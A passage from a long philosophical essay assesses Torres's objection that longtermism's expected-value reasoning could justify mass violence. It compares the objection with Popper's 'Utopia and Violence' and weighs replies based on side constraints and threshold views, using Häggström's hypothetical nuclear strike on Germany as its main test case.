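# Émile P. Torres's utopia-and-violence objection to longtermism

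## Longtermism and Popper's argument against utopian politics

According to the utopia-and-violence objection, longtermism values the far future so highly that its believers could justify almost any means of securing it, including mass violence. The objection's best-known proponent is Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Readers often connect it with "Utopia and Violence", a 1947 address by the philosopher Karl Popper.

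Longtermism is the view that positively affecting the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Strong longtermism makes the further claim that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in a wide range of present decisions. Someone who holds only the weaker view can still spend most of their effort on people alive today, but that choice is much harder to defend under strong longtermism.

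Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population stayed at eight billion.

To compare a small chance of preventing such a catastrophe with a sure benefit nearer home, longtermists usually turn to expected value. This is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

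$$EV(A) = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

Suppose one project will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion. The first has an expected value of 1,000 lives and the second 10,000, although the second will almost certainly achieve nothing. The formula sets no limit on the values that go into it. Their size depends on a theory of what is good, and total utilitarianism makes them very large. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, so adding happy lives makes the world better, and the loss from extinction includes every happy life that would otherwise have followed. Longtermists need not be total utilitarians, but the theory offers the most direct argument for the strong version of their view.

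Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, was a longtermist when they wrote *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), an introduction to existential risks, but later became a critic. In 2021, as Phil Torres, they published two essays against longtermism, one in *Current Affairs* in July and one in *Aeon* in October. Neither essay mentions Popper. The connection is in the arguments, and Popper's has to be explained on its own terms before we can judge how close the two are.

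### What Popper argued in 1947

Popper gave *Utopia and Violence* as an address at the Institut des Arts in Brussels in June 1947, according to the list of his papers at the Online Archive of California. The *Hibbert Journal* published it the following January (Popper 1948), and Popper reprinted it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). Two years after the Second World War, he thought the new atomic weapons might destroy civilization within the decade.

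The address begins with disagreement. When people must settle a dispute, Popper saw in the main two ways to do it: argument, with compromise where interests clash, or violence. A rationalist in Popper's sense would rather fail to convince an opponent than succeed in crushing one, and enters a discussion ready to lose it. Good intentions are no substitute for that readiness. People once burned others alive, Popper recalled, with the genuinely kind intention of saving souls from eternal fire. (Eternal fire is about as large a stake as anyone can put on the scales, so the example bears on more than religion.)

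Utopianism, in Popper's sense, is the view that rational politics must first fix an ideal final state of society and then choose the means to it. Popper thought that many people come to this view through reasoning that looks innocent. An action is rational only relative to some end, because acting rationally means making the best use of the available means to that end. Politics consists of actions, so anyone who wants to reform a state rationally must apparently decide what the best state would be before working out the steps. A smaller aim, such as a better school law, then counts merely as a means to the final one. On this view, the reformer needs a blueprint of the ideal society and another of the historical path to it.

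The problem begins with the choice of an end. Popper observed that no amount of physics can determine whether a scientist should build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb, and social science cannot determine the ideal society either. He thought ends were still open to criticism, and he tried to argue about them in the address itself. He granted that argument can help a great deal in reaching a decision, but held that it cannot establish an end so firmly that every reasonable person must accept it.

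Followers of rival ideals cannot prove one another wrong, yet each believes that rational politics can begin only once the goal is fixed. Popper compared their differences to religious ones and thought they left no room for tolerance. In his view, the Utopianist must win over competitors or else crush them.

The time needed to build an ideal society makes this worse, because the plan is rational only if its aim stays constant throughout. Society changes during those years, and people's ideas are liable to change too, including their ideas about what is worth building. If the aim shifts halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, making the sacrifices pointless. The planners can prevent this only by stopping people from changing their minds, so Popper expected them to use propaganda, suppress criticism and annihilate all opposition, down to the memory of competing ideals.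 They would also be claiming a foresight that no human being has. However benevolent the original aim, their subjects would suffer the familiar misery of tyranny, which is why Popper called Utopianism self-defeating as well as violent.

Popper wrote that the method is "likely to produce violence", which describes only a tendency, and one that depends on the ideal needing nearly everyone's cooperation. A commune, for example, can pursue its own utopia while the neighbours ignore it. *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope*, a chapter of the book *Apocalypse without God*, argues that realizing an ideal for a whole society usually requires much of that society to strive for it, including people with quite different hopes or none.

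Popper's argument is also weak on history. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1959) complained that one of his books was too abstract to reach the level at which mass violence arises, and could not see how anyone might trace Stalin's purges to a philosophical concept. The same complaint could be made about the address, which mentions religious wars and the dictators of its own day but does not trace any single case from blueprint to killing. It describes how violence could arise, but leaves open how often violence has arisen that way rather than from fear or ambition.

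Popper's longer books give another reason to distrust utopian politics, which would apply even if everybody agreed on the ideal. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains it, society is so complex that nobody can foresee the full effects of a large change. The planners end up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning". Because they change so many institutions at once, they cannot tell which change caused which result, and an authoritarian government silences the critics who might have told them. Popper preferred piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, observe the results and make corrections.

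### Concrete evils before ideal goods

Popper's alternative in the address is a rule of thumb that politics should remove concrete evils by direct means instead of trying to bring about abstract goods. For example, it should fight poverty by making sure that everybody has a minimum income, and disease by building hospitals and medical schools. He leaves the pursuit of happiness to private life.

The rule addresses the difficulty about ends. Popper held that people can agree fairly easily on the worst evils of their society, because the evils are present and sufferers can describe them to others. He thought we know ideal goods only from our own dreams and those of poets and prophets. Since people can agree more easily on evils than on ideals, there is less need to force agreement.

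Popper's argument also rests on a moral view, usually called negative utilitarianism, which gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Popper wrote that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, and especially not one person's pain by another's pleasure. Classical utilitarians disagree. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* contrasts Popper with Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who argued that happiness and suffering of equal size have equal moral weight. Total utilitarianism, in its standard form, also treats them symmetrically. Popper thought this symmetry was mistaken, and dangerous in practice because a benevolent dictator could use the greatest-happiness principle as an excuse.

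Near the end of the address, in the passage that matters most for longtermism, Popper denied that one generation's misery may serve as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. He added that neither the amount of happiness nor the number of generations who would enjoy it strengthens the case for such a sacrifice. These two quantities give the far future its great weight in expected-value calculations. For a total utilitarian, doubling the number of happy generations doubles the value at stake.

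This argument differs from the one about rival ideals. A plan might face no opposition and be certain to work, yet make everyone now alive miserable. The prediction about suppression would not apply to such a plan, but the moral rule would still forbid it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whom *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope* quotes, described the temptation to break such a rule. If someone really believes that a final solution to human problems is possible, Berlin asked, "what could be too high a price for that?" He thought the search for perfection was likely to lead to bloodshed. Torres's objection also depends on how much good the utopia promises, so it is closer to Berlin's question and Popper's remark about generations than to the long central argument of the address.

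Popper's reasons for the rule vary in strength. One is that all generations are transient, so transience cannot make any of them a mere means. Another is that all have an equal right to be considered, though our immediate duties are "undoubtedly" to the present generation and the next. Longtermists can readily accept the equal right, but they dispute the priority of nearby generations, and Popper gave no argument for it there. Popper also warned of a regress in which each period is sacrificed to the one after it. That is a fair worry about a paradise that keeps being postponed, but not about a plan with a fixed date for its benefits.

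The rule also leaves out cases where misery now would prevent greater misery later, since it only forbids trading one person's misery for another's happiness. Popper thought evils could be compared, since in the same address he asks reformers to meet present claims "without creating worse evils".

Popper did not oppose ideals or large reforms. He pointed out that many ideals once declared impossible had since been realized, including workable institutions for keeping civil peace without tyranny, and he saw no reason why an international court and an international police force could not succeed too. The address is not pacifist either. Popper argued that unlimited tolerance of the intolerant would destroy tolerance, so he wanted institutions that could distinguish aggression from resistance to it. A critic who uses Popper against longtermism therefore needs to show more than that it is ambitious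 or willing to plan far ahead.

### Can an ideal guide reform without violence?

Suppose a government has an ideal of a just society and works toward it over a long period, one law at a time, dropping whatever fails. Nothing in this description forces it to silence anyone. If such a government is possible, Popper seems to have blamed the ideal for what its more fanatical followers do.

*Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope* offers evidence from religion for the objection, although it shares Popper's fear of utopian violence. In a 2010 poll, more than a third of Americans expected the Second Coming of Christ before 2050, and almost all people with such beliefs live peacefully with their neighbours. Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island in the seventeenth century, believed most of his neighbours were damned. He defended their religious liberty because of that belief, reasoning that an unbeliever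 might later join the church and that persecution would corrupt it. Violent groups differ in believing that they must bring about the perfect world themselves, by force if necessary. The chapter recommends keeping the hope of utopia while admitting that nobody knows what the ideal society looks like or how to reach it. It concludes from this ignorance that the prospect of utopia can never justify violence, though a more certain aim, such as stopping an aggressor, sometimes can.

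Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, also questions the boundary between piecemeal and utopian reform, focusing on method. Popper wrote that the knowledge for large-scale planning does not exist "at present", which suggests that one day it might. The size of a reform would then be no guide to whether it was rational, even though "piecemeal" and "utopian" sound like words for small and large. Popper's own use of the distinction shows how hard it is to apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Popper wrote his major political works of the 1940s, he classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

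Popper gave the best answer in *The Poverty of Historicism*, in a passage that Cornelissen quotes. The piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the utopian has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. On this reading, Popper's argument applies to ideals that people refuse to revise, whatever the size of the reform. It therefore permits the gradual government with its provisional picture of justice. This narrows the argument, but what remains seems right, because the pressure to suppress dissent came from the need to hold the aim constant, and someone who is willing to change the aim does not have that need.

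This answer does not resolve Cornelissen's further objection. If science cannot choose between ends, it cannot choose Popper's either, so his preference for relieving misery over building happiness is one more decision that his account of scientific rationality cannot justify. Popper partly conceded this when he called the commitment to reason an irrational faith. There is still a practical argument for his preference, since people who will never agree on an ideal society can agree on the need to fight cholera. That argument is good when the evil is in front of them, but it helps much less with a catastrophe that nobody has yet lived through, because people may disagree about the danger as stubbornly as they do about the ideal.

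## How Torres argues from a vast future to extreme means

Torres first made the objection at length in *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* (2021), a short book that they put online some months before the essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Its main target is the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Put together from the three texts, the argument runs roughly like this:

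1. If humanity survives and colonizes space, the future could hold $10^{54}$ lives or more, most of them in computer simulations.
2. A happy life that never begins is as great a loss as a happy life cut short, so losing this future would outweigh any harm to people alive today.
3. Even a minute cut in the probability of losing it therefore has a greater expected value than saving billions of present lives.
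4. The right action is the one with the greatest expected value, whatever means it takes.
5. Killing a very large number of people would therefore be right if it lowered existential risk even slightly.
6. Some of the people who believe this have great power, or may come to have it.

Torres concludes that such people could justify almost anything, genocide included.

Torres rejects the idea that an unborn life counts the same as a lost one. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres imagines that Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to explode in 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy invents a technology that will stop a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If both acts cause the same loss of wellbeing, a total utilitarian has to treat them alike. Torres thinks many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to stop him (given perfect knowledge, which nobody ever has), but that torturing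 Suzy would be out of the question.

Most readers will probably find it hard to share the total utilitarian's indifference here, but the example does not settle how much weight possible people should get. Even if each counted for a thousandth as much as an actual person, $10^{54}$ of them would still make up almost all of the total.

Torres does less to defend the premise about means. In the *Current Affairs* essay *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, they put it conditionally, asking whether any means would be off-limits if the ends justify the means. They also acknowledge that some longtermists had proposed limits on what people may do for the sake of the far future. Anyone who accepts such a side constraint rejects premise 4 and can refuse the killing without denying that the future is enormously valuable.

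Torres objects to a narrower set of views than the word "longtermism" suggests. In *A Harmful Idea* they say they would call themselves a longtermist, though not "the sort that could provide reasons to nuke Germany".

### What Torres says believers would do

Torres makes three easily confused claims, with very different degrees of confidence: that longtermism implies some atrocity would be right, that someone could use it to excuse an atrocity, and that longtermists will actually commit one.

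In the *Current Affairs* essay, Torres quotes one of Bostrom's calculations and says it implies that "the morally right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings" for an even tinier cut in existential risk. But Bostrom was comparing the value of reducing risk with the value of saving lives. Torres also imagines the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million people and one that slightly raises the chance that $10^{14}$ future people will exist. Torres says they would have to flip a coin. That may be true, but neither button kills anyone. A person can think that preventing a catastrophe is worth more than a billion lives and still believe it would be wrong to kill a billion people to prevent it.

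Torres makes the claim about excuses more often. A reader called AlexHT quoted the short book's thesis in an Effective Altruism Forum thread of the same name: longtermism could be disastrous "if the wrong people" took it seriously, and it has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". Torres later told *Farsight*, for its article *Treacherous Utopia*, that "true believers" could use it to justify extreme measures, including violence. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom Torres quotes in *A Harmful Idea*, agreed that the longtermist lens can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything to increase our odds of surviving". Singer is a utilitarian, so even someone who accepts the underlying theory shares this concern.

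Torres's only claim about what longtermists will actually do is that people who believe the stakes are so high "may be quite willing to use extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. Another reader in the forum thread asked how likely Torres thought it was that, within a century, a genocidal act justified largely by longtermist ideas would kill a million people or more. Neither essay gives a figure. Anders Sandberg, a longtermist who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, told *Farsight* that he had never encountered a longtermist who condoned violence. His experience is decent evidence about his colleagues, but Torres worries mostly about politicians who might adopt the idea later.

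The claim about excuses is hard to refute by reading longtermist philosophy more closely, because an excuse need not be a valid argument. A leader who already wants to attack a rival needs a respectable public reason and may not care whether Greaves would endorse it. For the same reason, the claim is a weaker charge against the philosophy itself.

### The nuclear strike on Germany

Torres most often uses an example from Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, whose book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) is about the dangers of emerging technology. Torres quoted it in *Aeon*. In the example, the US president learns that someone in Germany is trying to destroy humanity with a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who this person is or where they are. A nuclear attack that killed everyone in Germany, about 83 million people, would remove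 the threat. Häggström worried about what a president who took Bostrom's argument to heart might do.

If $N$ is the number of lives lost should humanity end, the strike has the greater expected value when

$$\frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000} > 83{,}000{,}000$$

which means when $N$ is more than 83 trillion. The answer depends entirely on who goes into $N$:

| Lives lost if humanity ends | Expected deaths averted | Deaths from the strike |
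|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 8,000 | 83 million |
| $10^{14}$ | 100 million | 83 million |
| $10^{52}$ | $10^{46}$ | 83 million |

If only living people count, the strike kills more than ten thousand times as many people as it would save in expectation. With $10^{14}$ future lives, a figure Greaves and MacAskill had offered as a low one, it saves slightly more than it kills. With $10^{52}$, the strike could still be justified if the chance of doomsday fell from one in a million to about $10^{-44}$, which no intelligence service could tell from zero. A critic might find this the most worrying feature of the example, because a president who reasoned this way would hardly need evidence.

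The calculation also does not justify the strike on every longtermist estimate of the future population. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), argued that longtermism does not depend on simulations or space colonies, since there would be trillions of future people even if humanity lasted only as long as a typical mammal species. With five trillion future people, the strike would avert five million expected deaths, far fewer than it would cause. All these calculations assume that the attack works and sets off nothing worse.

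Häggström's own answer was not to bomb. According to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile blog series about the book, he held that one cannot do some things even if an expected-utility calculation favours them. The blogger thought this evaded the problem, and that Häggström should have stopped using such calculations for tiny probabilities. Bergström (2016), reviewing the book in a Swedish philosophy journal, found a similar tension, in that Häggström seemed to think humanity should put almost all available resources into preventing its own extinction but also resisted that conclusion.

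Torres's use of the example annoyed Häggström, who complained in a forum comment (collected on the page *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*) that Torres had repeatedly cited his work so as to give "the misleading impression that I share his anti-longtermism view". He added that the two had discussed this at length in 2020, without success. The complaint is fair, since *Current Affairs* readers who know Häggström only as someone who "disquietingly noted" the danger would not guess that he thinks existential risk deserves far more attention. The example is still a good one, because Häggström did warn that Bostrom's argument could lead a president to a massacre. But Häggström also shows that someone can take extinction very seriously and still oppose bombing Germany, and Torres's readers would have benefited from knowing that.

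### Bostrom's sentences and what surrounds them

The phrase "mere ripples" in the book's title comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, where he wrote that even the worst catastrophes so far, such as the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom begins the sentence by calling such events tragic for the people they affect, and Torres included those words in *Current Affairs*, so the dispute is over what the sentence means. Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom gives genocide as an example of a "terminal" outcome for the people it destroys, which suggests he didn't think it trivial. AlexHT's defence was that calling one thing smaller than another doesn't make the smaller thing unimportant. That is true, but when money and attention are limited, whatever comes second may get nothing, and this was part of Torres's complaint.

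The quotation about priorities is more troublesome for Torres. They quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four". Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, pointed out that the sentence starts with "for standard utilitarians". Balwit argued that Bostrom was working out what follows from one moral theory, and that he is not even a consequentialist. Torres replied that they were criticizing the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he held it, and that Singer had written about "Bostrom's view" in the same way. They added that total utilitarianism is integral to this kind of longtermism.

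That reply would have been fine if the essay had kept the three words. The argument against utilitarian longtermists works just as well with them. Without them, Bostrom seems to be telling everyone what to do, and a reader cannot see that rejecting utilitarianism is a way to avoid his conclusion.

Balwit raised a similar complaint about Bostrom's remark that a recoverable collapse of civilization would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next line, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered that those words do "virtually zero work" in Bostrom's thought, whereas the priority on existential risk matters a great deal. I think both Balwit and Torres have a point. The omitted line makes Bostrom sound much less callous, but it doesn't help us decide what to do when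 preventing one of the two disasters means accepting the other.

Torres also quotes Bostrom on what a very small reduction in risk is worth. Give $10^{54}$ future lives a 1 per cent chance of existing, Bostrom says, and lowering existential risk by just $10^{-18}$ of a percentage point is worth "a hundred billion times as much" as the lives of a billion people. As Torres quotes them, the figures do not match:

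$$10^{54} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{32}$$

A hundred billion times a billion is only $10^{20}$, so the stated result is too small by a factor of a trillion. Correcting it would strengthen both Bostrom's conclusion and Torres's alarm. Still, it is odd to base decisions on a method whose conclusion stays the same despite an error that large.

Torres's remaining evidence concerns policy. They wrote in *Current Affairs* that Bostrom had argued for keeping pre-emptive violence and global surveillance available as options. Bostrom did argue for this, but with conditions. The 2002 paper treats pre-emptive force as a last resort for cases where doing nothing would very probably lead to existential catastrophe, a far higher threshold than one chance in a million. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom hypothesized that technology could reach a level that would almost certainly devastate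 civilization by default, for instance because anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions, and he considered surveillance as a response. Belfield shares Bostrom's concern with existential risk but rejected the surveillance, arguing that the main threats come from states and large companies rather than individuals.

Balwit objected more generally that Torres reads philosophy papers as direct advice for everyday action or policy. Torres answered that the study of existential risk is meant to change the world, and that its prescriptions have reached very powerful people, including Elon Musk. Torres seems right about the field as a whole, but this is a poor reason to leave out the conditions Bostrom attached to his proposals, because a government acting on the proposals would need to know those conditions.

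### Torres's route to violence and Popper's

Torres's argument reaches violence in fewer steps than Popper's. Popper's planners turn violent because they cannot settle disputes about the ideal society by argument. In the German example, the president's calculation would come out the same even if every German shared his hopes for the galaxy. He doesn't need a blueprint either, as long as he expects the future to be large and good on the whole. Popper's remark that the number of future generations cannot strengthen the case for sacrificing this one does apply, because it rules out the multiplication used to justify the strike.

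The *Current Affairs* essay comes closer to Popper in its account of how critics are treated. Torres reported that three colleagues had dropped collaborations with them under pressure from longtermists. They also retold the story of Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, who said that the movement's Facebook group deleted his criticism within an hour and that an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism then phoned him and told him not to question the movement. If these accounts are accurate, they show a movement protecting its reputation rather badly, but they are far from Popper's tyranny. There is also evidence on the other side. Belfield came across Torres's short book on a course syllabus, where a committed longtermist had put it. In May 2021, the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators banned Torres for a year after an angry exchange in the comments on Belfield's article, but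 they cited name-calling and repeated accusations of lying, and said that others could still post and defend Torres's work there.

Neither of the 2021 essays names Popper, but other critics have made the connection. One critique of strong longtermism on the Effective Altruism Forum opens with a quotation from him. Torres's own language has sometimes come close to Popper's. When *Farsight* asked about better ways of thinking ahead, Torres praised positive images of the future and said, "It's about piecemeal change".

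### The Taiping rebellion and the thousand-year Reich

Torres supports the argument with historical examples. They told *Farsight* that Hitler promised Germans a thousand-year Reich, borrowing from Christian ideas about the end times, and that the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, a utopian and apocalyptic movement in nineteenth-century China, fought a war that killed more than 30 million people. In their short book, Torres links such movements to longtermism through millennialism, the belief that a world full of suffering will soon become a perfect one.

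AlexHT objected that none of this is part of longtermism, particularly the claim that the change will come soon. Torres replied that their target was "Bostromism", which combines total utilitarianism with transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Transhumanists do often describe the present human condition as wretched and something to escape, as in Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia". The comparison therefore fits Bostrom better than it fits, say, a longtermist who works on pandemic prevention and has no strong views about posthumans.

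The two cases show that people with visions of a perfect world have taken part in killing on an enormous scale. But Torres chose them because they ended that way, so they cannot establish how often such visions lead to killing. An estimate would also have to include the many believers who waited peacefully for the Second Coming. Both wars also had causes besides utopian hope, including German resentment after the First World War and the weakness of the Qing dynasty.

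The Nazi comparison also doesn't fit the danger Torres described in the *Taipei Times* (2023), which comes from combining a "utopian vision of the future marked by near infinite amounts of value" with utilitarian reasoning. The Nazis had a utopia of sorts, but they did not add up everyone's wellbeing impartially, and their victims counted for nothing. In the German example, the victims' wellbeing counts as much as anyone else's but is outweighed.

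Sandberg replied to Torres that any ideology can become dangerous. He said that religions have caused wars and that the search for justice and solidarity led to the Gulags, but he did not think this was a reason to give up on justice. The Soviet case is arguably a better parallel for Torres's argument than either of Torres's own, because Soviet leaders did ask living people to suffer for the happiness of later generations. But the Soviet Union also had secret police, a single party and no free press, and it is hard to say how much of the killing would have happened without those.

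## Replies about utopia, moral limits and expected value

Many longtermists reply that, unlike the rebels and dictators in Torres's examples, they have no particular paradise in mind. Belfield accepted many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom, but argued that they did not apply to the version of longtermism in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In Bostrom's work, a civilization that survives but never reaches technological maturity has suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord instead leaves it to later generations to decide what humanity's potential is for. He proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which people would work out their values before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space on a large scale. Belfield argued that if they then chose to stay on Earth and remain human, longtermists need not think that anything had gone wrong.

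One of Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute likewise complained that Torres had confused longtermism with technological utopianism, but admitted that some early longtermists had arguably made the utopian ideas too prominent.

Torres called the Long Reflection one of the silliest ideas they had come across. They also described a world of friendly green communities where everyone owns a kitten and nobody builds dangerous technology, and pointed out that it would count as an existential catastrophe. This is a good objection to Bostrom's definition, but it works against Ord only if the world's inhabitants have also closed off their descendants' choices, because Ord worried about preserving humanity as it is "forever".

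Leaving the goal open removes much of the pressure to silence dissent that Popper described, but carrying out the Long Reflection would bring some of it back. A single group that left to colonize space partway through could decide the outcome for everyone else, so somebody would have to stop it. Popper expected plans that need nearly everyone's cooperation to lead to force.

A utopia of digital people filling the Milky Way can account for nearly all of the future's expected value, even for a longtermist who finds it unappealing and thinks it almost impossible. On the highest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill consider in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), these people would number $10^{34}$ per century. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, the Forum critique that opens with Popper, points out that even a one-in-ten-billion chance of a single such century adds $10^{24}$ expected lives.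 If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, the total is only about $10^{14}$.

Some longtermists now want to do more than keep humanity's options open. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, rejects Bostrom's principle that impartial altruists should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. It argues that people can also influence the long-term future in many other ways, so following the principle can lead to harmful decisions. This is a good reason not to judge actions only by how much they reduce existential risk. But anyone who wants to improve the futures in which humanity survives needs a view about which of them are better, and Popper thought argument could not settle disagreements of that kind.

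### Is extinction a concrete evil?

A pandemic that killed everyone would be a concrete evil, and people can want to prevent it without agreeing on an ideal society. Popper feared that atomic weapons would destroy civilization. By this test, work to prevent extinction looks much more like building hospitals than building a utopia.

Most of the value that strong longtermism attaches to this work, however, comes from future happiness rather than from the deaths prevented. The difference shows in how much one should be willing to pay. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* takes Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that the best malaria charities save a life for about $4,000. With $10^{24}$ expected future lives, it would be just as cost-effective to spend the entire GDP of the United States on cutting existential risk by 0.0000000000005 per cent. If only the eight billion people now alive counted,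 the same money would have to cut the risk by more than 60 percentage points. (Both figures assume that the charities could go on saving lives at the same price, which they couldn't.)

Preventing extinction fits Popper's rule as long as the sacrifices it requires are roughly no greater than the deaths themselves would justify. Beyond that, longtermists are seeking sacrifices for an abstract good. The "not a utopia" reply answers Popper's argument about blueprints fairly well, but it does little to rule out killing the Germans in Häggström's example.

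### Side constraints and astronomical stakes

A side constraint against killing innocent people would forbid the president from bombing Germany, however many future lives are at stake. MacAskill accepts side constraints in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and denies that the ends always justify the means, a passage Bramble (2023) quotes in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*. Ord gives a more practical warning in *The Precipice* that people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense, but that one person acting without integrity could discredit the whole cause.

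Balwit added that several longtermist organizations publish warnings against doing harm for good ends, and that longtermists are unusually careful people, many of them vegetarians or regular donors to charity. This is better evidence about people who joined a small movement out of concern for others than about whoever might take up the idea once it is powerful. Still, Torres should have given side constraints more than a passing mention in *Current Affairs*.

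An absolute ban is hard to defend, though. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* asks what to do if killing one innocent person is the only way to save billions. Many deontologists, who believe that an act can be wrong even when it has the best results, give up the absolute ban in this case. They say that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of similar size. The result is a threshold view, on which side constraints hold only until the stakes pass some level.

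Suppose that killing someone is $k$ times as bad as failing to save someone. The strike on Germany then becomes permissible when

$$\frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000} > k \times 83{,}000{,}000$$

where $N$ is again the number of future lives. With $k$ at 1,000, $N$ has to exceed 83 quadrillion. That protects the Germans if the future holds $10^{14}$ people but not if it holds $10^{52}$, in which case $k$ would have to be more than $10^{38}$. People who hold threshold views usually have in mind a choice between one life and a thousand, or perhaps a million. A threshold that seems very strict in those cases gives almost no protection here.

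### What the stakes argument assumes

Greaves and MacAskill also appeal to the size of the stakes, in an argument meant to persuade non-utilitarians. Mogensen describes an early version of their principle in *Staking Our Future*: when the stakes are high, constraints tend to be insignificant in comparison, so one ought simply to do whatever is best. A president could cite that version to defend almost any action.

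The 2021 version is much narrower. Greaves and MacAskill say that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, there are "no serious side-constraints", and one's own interests are not too heavily involved. They argue that some of today's most important decisions meet these conditions, such as where to give money or which career to choose. For example, funding pandemic research instead of malaria nets violates nobody's rights. The principle is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, and *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls it "extremely modest" because a threshold view already goes further. Wilkinson also notes in *How to neglect the long term* how much the conditions limit the duty.

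So this argument neither permits nor forbids the strike, because it doesn't cover choices that involve serious side constraints. In a footnote on such choices, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They think it would not, because an absolute or nearly absolute ban is much more plausible for such grave acts, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good, as France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

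The point about alternatives is a good one, since the president could first call the German police. But the point holds only in "almost all cases", and a nearly absolute ban still has a threshold, which $10^{52}$ lives may well exceed.

Some philosophers would not count the future lives towards the threshold at all. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* describes David Wiggins's view that beneficence is restricted by its nature, so that the good an atrocity would do is no reason to commit it. Others refuse to add up small benefits to different people. In the German example, each victim is certain to die, whereas each future person's chance of existing rises by at most one in a million. If we compare these claims one person at a time, the strike is wrong for every $N$.

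Karri Heikkinen, in a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that views of this second kind conflict with strong longtermism in general. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views have implausible implications in other cases. They point out that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, like someone deciding whether to vote, could make only a tiny difference to any other individual's prospects, yet in at least some such cases people clearly ought to act. That is a fair objection to never adding up small benefits. But voting doesn't require killing bystanders, so one can add up small benefits when deciding whether to vote and still refuse to count them as a reason for a massacre. The refusal is harder to defend if the doomsday weapon is certain to work, because each future person's whole life is then at stake.

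Recent work has tried other ways to limit what we owe future people. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, Charlotte Unruh argues that we have no general duty to make things go best, only a limited duty to help others. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* objects that this would let someone decline to press a button that sends a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger, even if pressing it required no sacrifice. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future already have rights against us, as "expected persons", but that these are weaker than the rights of people alive now. He thinks this rules out strong longtermism but not moderate longtermism. His view would protect the Germans only if weak rights don't add up, since otherwise $10^{52}$ weak rights could outweigh 83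 million strong ones.

One of Torres's examples raises a further difficulty for side constraints. A runaway trolley will prevent five people from being born unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one living person. Torres says the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead would apparently divert it. An ordinary side constraint might not stop him, because many people who reject utilitarianism think it permissible to divert a trolley from five living people towards one. If the unborn count as much as the living, the same exception covers them. Torres avoids this by denying that the unborn count as much, which is simpler than adjusting the constraint but gives up much of the case for strong longtermism.

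### If the strike is itself dangerous

Many longtermists would reply that the president has miscalculated. They would attribute the violent conclusion to naive expected-value reasoning, which means acting on a simple estimate that leaves out side effects, error, bias and the value of following rules. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* raises concerns about fanaticism but calls the German example "melodramatic and implausible" because an unprovoked nuclear attack would obviously increase the risks.

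Suppose the strike removes the one-in-a-million threat but raises the probability of extinction by $d$ in other ways. Its net value in lives is then

$$(10^{-6} - d) \times N - 83{,}000{,}000$$

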